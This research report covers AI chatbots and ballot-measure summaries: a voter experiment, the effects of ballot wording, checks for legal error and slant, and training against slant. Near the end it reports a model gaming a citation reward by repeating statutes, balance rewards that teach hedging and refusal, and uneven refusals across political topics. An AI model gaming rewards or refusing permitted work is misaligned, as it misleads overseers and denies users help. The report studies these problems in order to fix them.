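The evidence on engagement is mixed. Before the quiz, participants had written down questions that mattered to their vote. When they later looked for the answers, BallotBot users spent about 44 seconds and guide users about 25, but both groups were equally likely to say they had found what they wanted. The extra time could reflect curiosity or just typing and waiting for a reply. The groups were also about equally likely to return to their source during the following week.

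BallotBot didn't make finding information seem like less work for most people. The researchers measured this by asking how much money each person would want for answering another question. BallotBot lowered that amount only among people who had just seen their quiz score and either knew little about the proposition beforehand or had no college education.

A week later, the lead in knowledge had disappeared, and the two groups gave equally good reasons for their voting plans, as graded by another AI model. People who had gone back to BallotBot in the meantime did better on the second quiz, while those who had gone back to the guide gave better reasons. Since people chose whether to return, these differences may be due more to who returned than to the sources.

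Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on how people voted, but the experiment was too small to rule out an important one. BallotBot users were more likely to report voting "yes" on each of the three propositions, by 1, 9 and 9 percentage points. Each estimate is based on fewer than 270 people. Their weighted average is about 6 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the one in Texas. An increase in "yes" votes would be hard to call partisan, because Proposition 33 appealed mainly to the left and Proposition 36 mainly to the right.

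The participants didn't resemble the electorate either. In the guide group, 53 percent said they had voted for Proposition 33, and 53 percent said the same of Proposition 36. Statewide, about 40 percent of voters supported Proposition 33 and about 70 percent supported Proposition 36. Because both groups got official information, the experiment shows how a chatbot compares with the guide, but not how a slanted summary would affect readers.

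### Why Proposition 39 is a poor test

Proposition 39 appears to be a case in which a title reduced support for a measure. Its supporters had cited national polls in which members of both parties favored voter identification. After a judge let the "Prohibits citizens from voting" title stand, the measure lost badly. *California voters reject conservative voter ID proposal* (Lathan, 2026) reported that about 60 percent had voted "no" with 49 percent of the votes counted. The final margin may differ.

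A Berkeley poll came in between, in August, a month after the attorney general introduced the new title. NBC Palm Springs' *California Voters Divided on Propositions 39 and 40, New Poll Finds* (2026) reported 42 percent in favor and 51 percent against, but did not include the question the pollsters asked.

The drop from the national polls to the August poll could have causes other than the title. The national polls asked Americans about a general idea, while the August poll asked Californians about a specific measure with its own rules for mail ballots, so the answers could have differed even if the questions had used identical words.

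The title can't easily explain what happened after August either, because it didn't change again. Support on election night was about 40 percent, close to the August figure, while opposition had grown by 9 points. Most of the 7 percent who hadn't taken a side seem to have voted "no". Some may have done so after reading the title on their ballot, but they had also been exposed to the campaign.

That campaign gave voters plenty of other reasons. Lathan reports that Democratic leaders were united in opposing the measure and that Republicans around the country put $37 million behind it. In the official voter guide, California Secretary of State's *Prohibits Citizens from Voting Unless They Present Government-Issued Identification*, opponents urged voters to "STOP TRUMP'S POWER GRAB", while supporters insisted that the measure was "NOT ABOUT DONALD TRUMP". In a state where most voters oppose Trump,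 the link to him was a stronger cue than the interest-group endorsements that weakened the effect of wording in the 2010 survey.

Proposition 39 lost 60–40, so a different title would have had to persuade 10 percent of all voters to switch sides to produce a tie. That is more than the average effect of the Texas warning, which appeared on local bond questions that most voters knew much less about. The title may have reduced support for Proposition 39, but it is unlikely to have caused the defeat.

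Measuring the effect of the 2026 California title would require voters who saw a different title in the same election, but every Californian got the same one. Such a comparison was possible in 2010, when Fresno County mistakenly kept the original language for two propositions after a court had ordered changes. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* uses that mistake to study wording in a real election.

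Wording can also influence the campaign, which makes its effect even harder to isolate. Fox and Hounds Daily's *Politics and the English Language at the Ballot Box* (2016) argued that a confusing label for Proposition 58, on bilingual education, meant its backers did not have to persuade anyone. Proposition 39's opponents had a similar advantage because the ballot title nearly repeated their slogan.

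### How large an effect is plausible

A change in wording could plausibly move the "yes" vote by 5 to 12 points on a measure that few people have heard of. The Texas results support that range, but they come from a blunt warning in capital letters about voters' own money. Most differences between two competent summaries should therefore have smaller effects. On a famous measure with a clear party divide, a shift of a few points seems more realistic. Nobody has measured the effect in enough such contests to give a more exact estimate.

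A slanted chatbot answer would reach fewer people than a slanted ballot title. In the October 2026 Pew survey, 8 percent of adults said they were using chatbots for election information. If the same share of voters asked a chatbot about a particular measure, which is probably an overestimate, and slanted answers switched 10 percent of them from "yes" to "no," the "yes" vote would fall by 0.8 points. That could reverse only a very close result, though Proposition 32 came near that range in 2024, with about 49 percent voting "yes."

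But a chatbot answers questions about measures in every state, so a consistent slant could tip several close contests in the same direction. AI summaries in search results would spread the slant to people who never open a chatbot. A slant toward whatever each user already believes would change fewer results, because some of the effects would cancel out.

Chatbots could also make official wording matter less. Very few people in the 2012 survey clicked through to the full text, whereas everyone given the chatbot in the BallotBot study asked it at least one question. For an obscure bond question, a chatbot could tell voters the size of the tax increase, the purpose of the loan and which groups support or oppose it. Voters facing such questions could benefit most from a chatbot, but it could also mislead them most easily because they have little else to check its answer against.

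## How slant and legal error can be detected

Voters can rarely check a summary of an obscure measure themselves, but the office or company that publishes it can test it first. A checker can find legal errors by comparing the summary with the law, and slant by comparing how the summary treats each side.

The simplest automatic tests count the words that a summary shares with a reference text. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) explains that these scores are a poor guide to accuracy because they ignore synonyms and give every word equal weight. "The tax on capital gains would fall" and "The tax on capital gains would not fall" differ by only one word. Other tests convert each text into numbers that represent its meaning, but two sentences on the same subject can get similar numbers even if they state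 different facts. Malin and colleagues found that a language model's judgment was usually the closest to a person's. The model often judges a summary by checking whether a source text supports each claim in it, which is called an entailment check.

### Checking claims and provisions

A full fidelity check has three steps:

1. Split the summary into separate claims.
2. Decide whether the source supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
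3. List the source's key provisions and see how many the summary covers.

The results give two scores:

- Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary
- Recall = key provisions covered ÷ all key provisions in the source

The false but even-handed summary of the invented rent bill makes one claim about each section.

| Claim in the summary | What the bill provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
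| A sitting tenant's rent could rise by at most 5 percent in any twelve months | The same | Supported |
| Homes would be exempt for ten years | Fifteen years | Contradicted |
| A landlord who knowingly broke the limit would pay the state a fine of three times the excess | The landlord pays the tenant | Contradicted |
| Cities and counties could not enforce a lower limit | The same | Supported |

Two of the four claims are correct, so precision is 50 percent. Recall is 100 percent if any mention of a provision counts, and 50 percent if only correct mentions count. A summary that gave only the 5 percent limit would have a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 25 percent, so a checker needs both scores.

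Precision also depends on how the checker splits the sentences. The sentence about the fine contains two true claims (the landlord must have acted knowingly, and the amount is three times the excess) and a false one (the state gets the money). Counting these separately gives four correct claims out of six, or 67 percent, for the same text. Sending every contradicted claim to a person therefore makes more sense than setting a pass mark, especially since the Massachusetts tax cut lost its place on the ballot over a single claim.

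A summary's recall, the share of key provisions it covers, depends on who lists those provisions. The official title of Idaho's abortion initiative covered two of the four features that the court required, a recall of 50 percent, but nobody had agreed on a list when the attorney general wrote the title.

Neither score measures slant. The true but slanted summary of the rent bill gets 100 percent on both.

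### Running the check on the Massachusetts tax summary

The Massachusetts petition, *Initiative Petition for a Law Relative to Reducing the State Personal Income Tax Rate*, is short enough to check by hand. It mentions interest, dividends and "Part B taxable income", but not wages or capital gains.

| Claim in the official summary | Petition alone | Tax code after the petition's changes |
|---|---|---|
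| The rate on interest and dividends would fall | Supported | Supported |
| The rate on wages and salaries would fall | Not addressed | Supported |
| The rate on capital gains would not fall | Not addressed | Contradicted for most long-term gains |
| The new rates would be 4.67, 4.33 and then 4 percent | Supported | Supported |

The summary only implies the claim about capital gains, through the words "other than", so a program that splits the text into claims could miss it. The program might instead extract the true claim that the rate would fall on income other than interest, dividends and capital gains.

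Even if the program lists the right claim, checking it against the petition can't expose the error. The false claim about capital gains and the true claim about wages both get the result "not addressed", so an editor would have no reason to suspect one more than the other. Adding the legal definition of Part B income would confirm the claim about wages but wouldn't settle the one about capital gains, because the link for capital gains is in subsection (c) of the tax code's section on rates, which the petition doesn't mention.

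A claim that a rate would fall compares the law after a "no" vote with the law after a "yes" vote. The petition contains only instructions for editing the current code, so a checker has to make those edits and work out the rate before and after them.

The rate on most long-term gains is 5 percent under the current code and would be 4 percent from 2029 under the amended code. Subsection (c), which takes its rate from subsection (b), is worded identically in both, so software that highlighted every changed word in the code would also miss the tax cut. The checker has to compare what the two versions require.

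Checking a summary against even a single section of law takes some care. The version of the section that the Massachusetts legislature publishes online still gives a Part B rate of 5.3 percent, followed by a formula that has since reduced the rate to its minimum of 5 percent. A program that stopped at the first figure would wrongly flag the summary's correct statement that the rate was 5 percent in 2024.

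A program can search a whole legal code for references to the passages that a measure would change, whereas nobody could reread the code for every measure. A search for references to subsection (b) would have found subsection (c) immediately. The legal research tool STARA, which did well on unemployment law, adds the provisions that a section cites, but this check would need the provisions that cite the section. The search could still miss a law that depends on the tax rate without citing the subsection. The charitable deduction, available only in years when the rate is 5 percent, may be an example.

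The checker also needs the amended code to test a correction. For example, "The rate on long-term capital gains would fall as well" is too broad and should say "most long-term capital gains". According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Tax Expenditure Budget*, the state taxes long-term gains on collectibles at 12 percent, after a 50 percent deduction, and the petition would not have changed that.

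A newer petition with the same title would start its cuts in 2029 and would also delete clause (a)(1), which sets the rates for short-term gains and collectibles. The two replacement paragraphs cover interest and dividends, and Part B income, so the code would no longer have a rate for short-term gains unless another provision supplies one. This could be a drafting error. But a summary that mentioned only lower rates on interest, dividends and wages could pass a check against the petition and still omit a much larger change for some investors.

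A checker should compare a summary with existing law and not try to predict later legislation. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court judges summaries against existing law, and the attorney general's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that a "third rate" would change under that law.

### How often an entailment check fails

*When Citations Mislead* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested how well seven models could decide whether a source supports a claim. The sources were 85 decisions by New York's highest court, and a model wrote 3,396 claims about them. A quarter of the claims were true, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter added plausible content that wasn't in it. The seven models saw the whole decision with each claim.

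The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 97 percent right, though the researchers had also used it to build the test. The weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, got 81 percent. On average, the models wrongly accepted 4 percent of the contradicted claims and 15 percent of those with invented content, but Llama accepted 49 percent of the latter. The models were much better at spotting altered conditions, such as "admissible regardless of" in place of "admissible if", and labeled 97 percent of these correctly. This suggests they could help catch summaries that state a rule too broadly.

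The models wrongly rejected about 2.2 percent of true claims. At that rate, if errors were independent, the check would wrongly flag about one in five accurate ten-claim summaries.

Demir and Canbaz suggest letting several models vote. Their figures show little benefit from a simple vote among all seven models, because at least four were wrong on 4.7 percent of the claims, while Gemini 3 Flash alone was wrong on about 3 percent. Disagreement between models would still be a good reason to have a person check a claim, since only eight claims were misjudged by all seven.

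Some of the hardest test claims raise a problem for plain-language summaries. In one case, the court upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of the state's traffic law without explaining what the section covers. The test claim said the case was about "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". Demir and Canbaz accept that this is legally accurate, but they labeled it unsupported because the decision doesn't include that description. They criticized the models for relying on outside legal knowledge.

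Their rule makes sense for checking a lawyer's citation. But it would penalize the author of a bill summary for translating a section number into words that voters understand. A model that relies on memory, however, may recall an old version of the law or another state's version. It is safer to give the checker the text of every section the bill cites, so it can confirm the translation.

### A trained measure of legal meaning

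JUDGEBERT is a small model that scores how well a simplified passage keeps its legal meaning. To train it, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (*JUDGEBERT*, 2025) had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from French-language home and car insurance forms used in Quebec. Five law students then compared each simplified version with the original, without seeing the rest of the contract.

A student first decided whether the new version was accurate, imprecise or plainly wrong. An accurate version started at 10 points, an imprecise one at 6 and a wrong one at 1. The student then took off a point for each error, with 1 as the minimum. There were four kinds of error:

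- invented facts
- omissions of essential facts
- inconsistent use of a term
- confusions, where the new version conflicts with the original

Leaving out the maximum payout lowers the score by one point, the same as switching between "automobile" and "vehicle", although the starting score can reflect how serious a mistake is.

The students agreed on legal meaning only slightly more than chance would produce, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of them were much stricter than the other three. The researchers averaged the five scores and trained JUDGEBERT to predict the average.

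On passages it hadn't been trained on, JUDGEBERT's scores correlated at 0.74 with the students' average, compared with 0.46 for the best existing measure. Its scores were typically off by about 1.7 points. Most of the competing measures were designed for English, so the comparison probably overstates JUDGEBERT's advantage.

A second version reached 0.97, mainly because the test had become easier. The researchers had added pairs of identical sentences and pairs of unrelated ones, which made up two-thirds of the enlarged data. On that data, the best existing measure's correlation also rose, from 0.46 to 0.94. The extra pairs also fixed a fault in the first version, which had not given identical sentences the top score or unrelated ones zero.

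Beauchemin and colleagues also report that neither version ever scored a passage above the students' average. Erring only on the low side would be safer, but it is odd for a model trained to match an average, which should sometimes score too high.

JUDGEBERT may not work on bills, because it was trained on a few hundred insurance passages. It also compares two passages without using any other law as context, so it would miss a link like the one in Massachusetts. An entailment check is more useful to an editor because it identifies the faulty claim, while a score of 6 shows only that something is wrong.

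### BillSum and the risk of a house style

BillSum is a public collection of bills from Congress and California with official summaries. The Congressional Research Service wrote the summaries of the federal bills. Researchers used to score a model on BillSum mostly by counting the words its summaries shared with the official ones. *Thomson* instead used another model to judge each summary against the official one.

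This kind of judge may not distinguish current models very well. In *Thomson*'s broader results for legal summarization, which appear to include BillSum, ten large models scored between 82.5 and 90 out of 100. Gemma 4, a much smaller model (31 billion parameters), scored 89.4, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.3. The models may be about equally good, or the judge may miss mistakes that a lawyer would catch. CRS accepted fewer than 3 percent of the summaries in its test of earlier models, so a high score from a model judge is not evidence that an agency would publish that model's summaries.

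Using an official summary as the reference also encourages models to imitate its style. Suppose the reference for the rent bill says only that cities and counties could not enforce a lower limit, and a model's summary adds that tenants in a city with a 3 percent limit would lose that protection. This is true, and those tenants need to know it, but the judge could mark it as invented because the reference doesn't mention it. The highest-scoring model might therefore be the one that best imitates CRS, even if another model explains bills better.

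Giving the judge the bill as well as the reference would reduce this risk. Researchers could also test the judge by rewriting some of the official summaries in plain language, having a lawyer confirm that the meaning is the same, and submitting the rewrites for scoring. If the rewrites scored lower than the originals for accuracy or completeness, the judge would be rewarding style.

### Three ways to look for slant

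Anthropic tests for slant with pairs of requests from opposite sides. For example, one user might ask for an article that supports environmental policies and another for an article that opposes them. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, adapted this method to compare 11 models in 16 languages. A judge model gives three scores:

- **Even-handedness:** whether the model helped both users to a similar degree or declined both requests. The judge considers the evidence and persuasiveness of the two answers as well as the model's willingness to help.
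- **Refusal:** how fully the model did what each user asked, on a five-point scale.
- **Hedging:** how many caveats and opposing arguments it added to each answer, also on a five-point scale.

Refusals and hedging suggest slant only when they differ between the two answers. A model that gives both users the same caveats may be annoying, but it isn't slanted.

The judge found 14.5 percent of 12,318 pairs uneven. In those pairs, the model favored the request supporting a policy or idea 11.5 times as often as the request opposing it. The grading instructions always labeled the supportive request as dialogue A, so a judge that tended to favor the first answer could have produced some of this difference. That tendency probably doesn't explain all of it, because the judge also found more hedging in answers to the opposing requests when it graded each answer separately.

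A paired-prompt test measures how a model treats its users. It doesn't show whether a particular summary is slanted. For that, a checker can compare coverage of the provisions that each side wants voters to know about:

Coverage gap = share of supporters' provisions covered − share of opponents' provisions covered

Suppose, using invented numbers, that supporters of a housing bill stress five of its provisions and opponents stress four others. A summary covers four of the supporters' provisions and one of the opponents'. Coverage is 80 percent for supporters and 25 percent for opponents. The summary therefore favors supporters by 55 points, even if every sentence in it is true.

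Either side can manipulate its list. If opponents split one of their omitted provisions into three, their list grows from four to six. Their coverage falls to 17 percent and the gap widens to 63 points, although the summary hasn't changed. Both sides therefore need to agree on the lists before they see the summary. A summary that covers nothing has a gap of zero, so the checker should also report recall.

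In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) propose a similar check for debates. They map the arguments for and against each proposal, then test whether the summary keeps the same balance of support. In their worked example, a quarter of the arguments about one proposal are in favor. The check detects a summary that omits all the arguments against that proposal, but gives a perfect balance score to one that omits all the arguments in favor, because opposition still outweighs support. Comparing each side's share of coverage would detect this omission.

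Coverage doesn't measure loaded words or misleading emphasis, so a third check uses readers. Equal numbers of supporters and opponents rate the text without knowing who wrote it, and say which side any slant helps. The checker should report the two groups separately. Suppose that 70 percent of supporters think a title helps the opponents, but only 10 percent of opponents agree. The average of 40 percent would hide the fact that nearly all the complaints come from one side. If 50 percent of opponents agreed, the evidence would be much stronger, because half of the people whom the slant helps would have noticed it. (These numbers are invented too.)

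### Testing the two titles for Proposition 39

California's attorney general gave the same measure two titles. The petition title was "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements," and the ballot title was "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification." The table shows what each check would probably flag.

| Check | "Establishes additional…" | "Prohibits citizens…" |
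|---|---|---|
| Claims against the law | Nothing | Mail voters would write four digits, not present identification |
| Coverage gap | Leaves out the rejection of ballots, which favors supporters | Leaves out citizenship checks, which may favor opponents |
| Paired prompts | No result without an opposite measure | No result without an opposite measure |
| Balanced readers | Perhaps "voter identification", the supporters' term | Probably "prohibits citizens" |

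For the coverage gap, suppose that supporters stress the identification rule and the citizenship checks, while opponents stress the rejection of ballots. The petition title covers both of the supporters' topics but not the opponents' topic, so the gap is 100 percentage points in the supporters' favor. The ballot title covers one of the supporters' two topics and the opponents' only topic, so the gap is 50 percentage points in the opponents' favor.

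If the opponents' list also includes the measure's cost, which neither title mentions, the ballot title that the supporters sued over covers 50 percent of each side's list and no longer has a gap. The other title still has a gap of 100 points. The gap can be useful for starting a discussion, but it is a poor basis for a ruling when the lists contain so few provisions.

To use paired prompts, a checker would need the same author's title for an opposite measure, such as one that forbids officials to ask voters for identification. If that title were "Prohibits officials from verifying voters' identity", both titles would emphasize what the measure takes away. A title like "Protects access to the ballot" would suggest a slant. The office's similar descriptions of earlier voter-identification measures can't show whether the author is slanting titles, because those measures were all on the same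 side of the issue.

Probably only readers would object to the word "citizens". It barely affects precision or coverage, and a model judge might flag it only if its instructions mentioned loaded words.

### Judges that disagree

Amayuelas and colleagues chose their judge after comparing three models on the same 2,419 pairs of answers. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9 percent of the pairs even-handed, and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2 percent that way. Cohere's Command A rated pairs of its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two judges did. It also seemed to reverse the refusal scale, because its scores tended to fall when the others' rose.

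The researchers examined 12 disagreements between Gemini and GPT by hand and sided with Gemini in 11. In some cases, a user had asked for arguments against a policy and the model had listed them only to rebut each one, yet GPT still counted this as help. The result is a good reason to prefer Gemini, but 12 cases are very few, and the researchers had no independent human grades.

The judge must also rate how persuasive each answer is, so its own political views can affect the score. A more reliable procedure would use judges from several developers, exclude any that wrote the answers, and repeat each comparison with the answers in the opposite order. People from both sides would then grade a sample.

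Without such steps, one model's score can vary a lot between tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 was even-handed in 81 percent of its pairs in Amayuelas and colleagues' study, and scored 92 percent for political neutrality in *Thomson*. The tests used different questions, so both figures could be right, but neither is a general measure of the model's neutrality.

### Prompts in other languages

A model that passes a slant test in English may fail it in another language. Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the model's own arguments for and against. The prompt's language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did.

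However, systematic variation was only 12 percent of the total. The other 88 percent was variation among passages that the same model wrote on the same topic and in the same language, each from a differently worded prompt. A test with one prompt per topic is therefore unreliable in any language.

No language leaned the same way on every topic, so no standard correction can turn an English result into a Spanish or Vietnamese one. Some of the difference between languages may come from how the prompts were translated, since the researchers used only one translation for each language. A service that publishes summaries in several languages faces the same uncertainty and should check every version for slant and legal errors before voters see it.

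### Measures with no opposite

Paired tests work best when the two sides make comparable requests. Amayuelas and colleagues dropped the topics of trust and political orientation because neither had a clear case for and against. They kept democracy, although many people would want a model to add more caveats to an argument against it than to one for it. An uneven score on such a topic could reflect the evidence or widely shared values rather than a political slant.

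Ballot measures have the same problem. The opposite of a bond for school repairs is simply not borrowing the money, which nobody puts on a ballot. A researcher could invent an opposite measure, but it might have different costs and weaker evidence behind it. A model could then describe the two measures differently and still be accurate.

The coverage gap also fails when both sides argue about a single provision. California's Proposition 8 did one main thing, so a title that mentioned it would cover everything either side wanted to discuss. The gap would be zero whether the title said the measure limited marriage or eliminated same-sex couples' right to marry. Readers from both sides could still compare the two wordings, but they might not agree on which was neutral.

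## How models can be trained against slant and legal error

Developers can use a test for slant or legal error to train a model as well as to check its work. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request, a program or another model gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. A model can learn to raise the reward in ways nobody wanted, and training can damage qualities the reward doesn't measure.

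### What developers and the US government want

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document, *Claude's Constitution*, the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it to create training data and rank Claude's responses. Anthropic wants Claude to treat competing political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

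OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) says ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", but objectivity is only the default. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules of an earlier version, and OpenAI says users and developers can override most of its guidelines. An official who wanted a slanted ballot title could therefore ask for one, although Mowshowitz's list also includes a rule against targeted political manipulation.

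The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets two principles for the AI models that the US government buys. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful, prioritize objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan, and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. GovExec (2025) reported that agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies, and a letter from the Department of Energy (2026) describes the principles as ones agencies must enforce. The rule doesn't cover state attorneys general, and probably doesn't cover CRS, which works for Congress. It could still affect the models they use, because companies often sell the same models to everyone.

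For a bill summary, truth-seeking is close to fidelity, and the other principle is close to neutrality. Together they would require a summary of Missouri's Amendment 5 to mention the wider sales tax without using either campaign's slogans. The principles don't settle which effects to include when they don't all fit, the issue in many of the court cases. The ban on intentional judgments doesn't cover slant that no developer intended, such as the fuller coverage that models gave left-of-center parties in European debates.

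Training should also reflect what people ask for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51 percent of US conversations were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. People more often wanted information that could help them decide, such as a candidate's position on an issue. In most research on political training, however, models argue for one side or assess a controversial topic.

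### Political consistency training

Some slant is visible only when a reader compares two answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a similar one of Islam.

Their test has 50 pairs of subjects from opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or labor unions and the Chamber of Commerce. For each pair, the researchers ask a model to describe both subjects as good, bad, right and wrong, using five forms of request. That makes 1,000 pairs of answers. A judge model then gives two scores:

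- Sentiment Consistency measures whether the two answers use similar rhetoric. The judge compares them using a list of 38 techniques, including selective evidence, loaded words and burying information in the middle of a paragraph.
- Helpfulness Consistency measures how fully each answer does what the user asked.

Helpfulness Consistency is an average, so it can miss unequal treatment of the two sides. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50 percent, the same as a model that helped each side halfway.

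For training, the researchers took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half of the roughly 1,000 training prompts asked how good or bad a particular position or figure was. The model earned up to 2 points for a direct, well-supported answer and lost 2 for a refusal. The other half simply asked the model to "tell me about" a topic. For each of those topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already written one answer with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin. The judge placed the model's answer between these two and also rated its substance. Multiplying the points for balance by the points for substance gave the reward:

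| Answer to "Tell me about gun control" | Balance | Substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted, with a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, with an empty conclusion such as "the debate continues" | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, but purely descriptive | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Because of the multiplication, a model earns no reward for a balanced answer that says nothing. The researchers used this reward to train Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Gemini was the judge during training and GPT-5.5 afterward.

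| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's even-handedness instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The trained model had the highest average of the two scores with each of four judges. It also improved from 82 to 98 percent on Anthropic's paired-prompt test, which uses quite different requests. By contrast, written instructions to be even-handed raised one of Claude's scores and lowered the other by about the same amount.

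A sentiment score of 61.5 percent still leaves a lot of slant. If the percentage is a simple rescaling of the judge's marks (0 for no bias, 1 for slight, 2 for frequent), the judge marked between 39 and 77 percent of the pairs as biased to some degree. The midpoint also depends on Gemini's version of left-wing and right-wing spin. And some pairs don't obviously deserve equal treatment, such as empathy and logic, or the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker and the far-right activist Nick Fuentes.

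Whether the training harmed the model's general ability is unknown. Phan and colleagues conclude that it preserves helpfulness, but they measured helpfulness only on political requests. They report no before-and-after tests of mathematics, coding, summarization or factual accuracy. Accuracy is a particular concern because high helpfulness marks require specific evidence, such as dates and statistics, but the judge isn't instructed to check whether the evidence is true, so a model could earn those marks with invented statistics.

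The reward would also need to change for bill summaries. A good official summary describes a measure without reaching a verdict, so it would earn zero, while a strongly slanted assessment would earn 3. Developers could still compare matched subjects but would have to redefine substance as stating the measure's legal effects.

### Training on slanted examples

Much of the available writing about ballot measures comes from campaigns, so a developer may have plenty of slanted examples and few neutral ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could learn from slanted text without becoming equally slanted. The method labels each training example with the viewpoint it reflects. After training, the user supplies a label for the viewpoint they want.

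The researchers created 3,240 pairs of political prompts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond in one of four editorial voices: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative, or strongly conservative. They then trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One was trained without labels, one with the correct label for each response, and one, the control, with the same labels in random order. The control shows whether any gain comes from the labels' meaning or just from extra words in the prompt.

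For the test, the researchers used the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers to 1,350 new pairs of prompts.

| Version of the model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |
| Original model, without this training | 82.0% |

Correct labels clearly helped and shuffled ones did not, so the model must have learned something from what the labels meant. But all three kinds of training made the model less even-handed, and correct labels prevented only a little under half of that loss. A developer who already has an even-handed model should not train it on campaign material just because labels are available. The original model refused more often than the trained versions, and the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the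 training responses, which may have affected the scores.

The method may also be unreliable. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues tried to use labels to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to addition problems. The method worked well in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three.

For ballot measures, a developer could label arguments from the official voter guide "supporter" or "opponent" and then request a "nonpartisan" summary. This might reduce slant in the wording, but it wouldn't add a legal effect that both campaigns left out.

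### Training for fidelity

The simplest way to train for fidelity is to have a model imitate expert summaries, as the French tax administration did with LLaMandement. Training makes each word of the expert's summary more likely, so a word that reverses the legal meaning counts about as much as any other. The model also learns the experts' habits, including what they leave out.

Another method trains a model on pairs of its own summaries, one more accurate than the other. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) generated two summaries of each document that differed by only a few words, then scored both against the source with two automatic measures. They kept a pair only if the same summary scored higher on both measures, and trained the model to be more likely to produce that summary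 than the other.

Training on pairs of similar summaries helps the model learn from the factual difference between them rather than from style. For the invented rent bill, a useful pair would be "exempt for their first fifteen years" and "exempt for their first ten years". Ye and colleagues reported consistent gains for four models, but the texts were news articles and Reddit posts.

They also found that Llama 3.2's summaries of news articles scored 86 out of 100 for factual accuracy when the model searched for the most probable sequence of words, and about 67 when it picked words partly at random. A service that summarizes bills could try this simpler change before paying for any training.

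Requiring two measures to agree removes some mistakes from the training data, but not those that both measures share. Neither of Ye and colleagues' measures uses information from outside the source document, so this training wouldn't teach a model to catch links to other laws, like the one in Massachusetts.

A developer could also penalize models for omitting exceptions, which all four models in the Vietnamese study commonly did. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a similar reward for models that translate statutes into computer code, based partly on whether the code has the same scope and exceptions as the statute. For summaries, a lawyer could list the exceptions in each bill, and the model would lose points for each one it left out. The lawyer would have to give important exceptions more weight. Otherwise, a model with a 50-word limit could score higher by including two trivial exceptions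 than by explaining a major one.

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested an extra reward for citing genuine statutes. When that reward stayed fixed throughout training, the model apparently learned to raise its score by citing the same correct statutes repeatedly. A version whose extra reward changed during training earned less of it but did better on the legal task. A reward for mentioning exceptions could have the same problem if it counted every mention.

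Research on medical summaries suggests that instructions without training may not keep a model faithful to its source. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three models summarize 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, and told them to use only the trial record. In a sample of 51 summaries, unsupported claims were still the worst problem, averaging 1.55 on a scale where 1 is a clear violation and 3 is fully faithful. That average is rough because one person did all the rating. Adding related research papers to the prompt raised the average probability that the record supported a sentence by only about 1.3 percentage points.

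### How a reward for balance can teach vagueness

Phan and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only for balance will learn to hedge, refuse and present both sides instead of answering. Claude 3 Opus, an older model in their comparison, fits that description. It had the highest sentiment score of any Claude model they tested (48.6 percent) and the lowest helpfulness score (24.4 percent).

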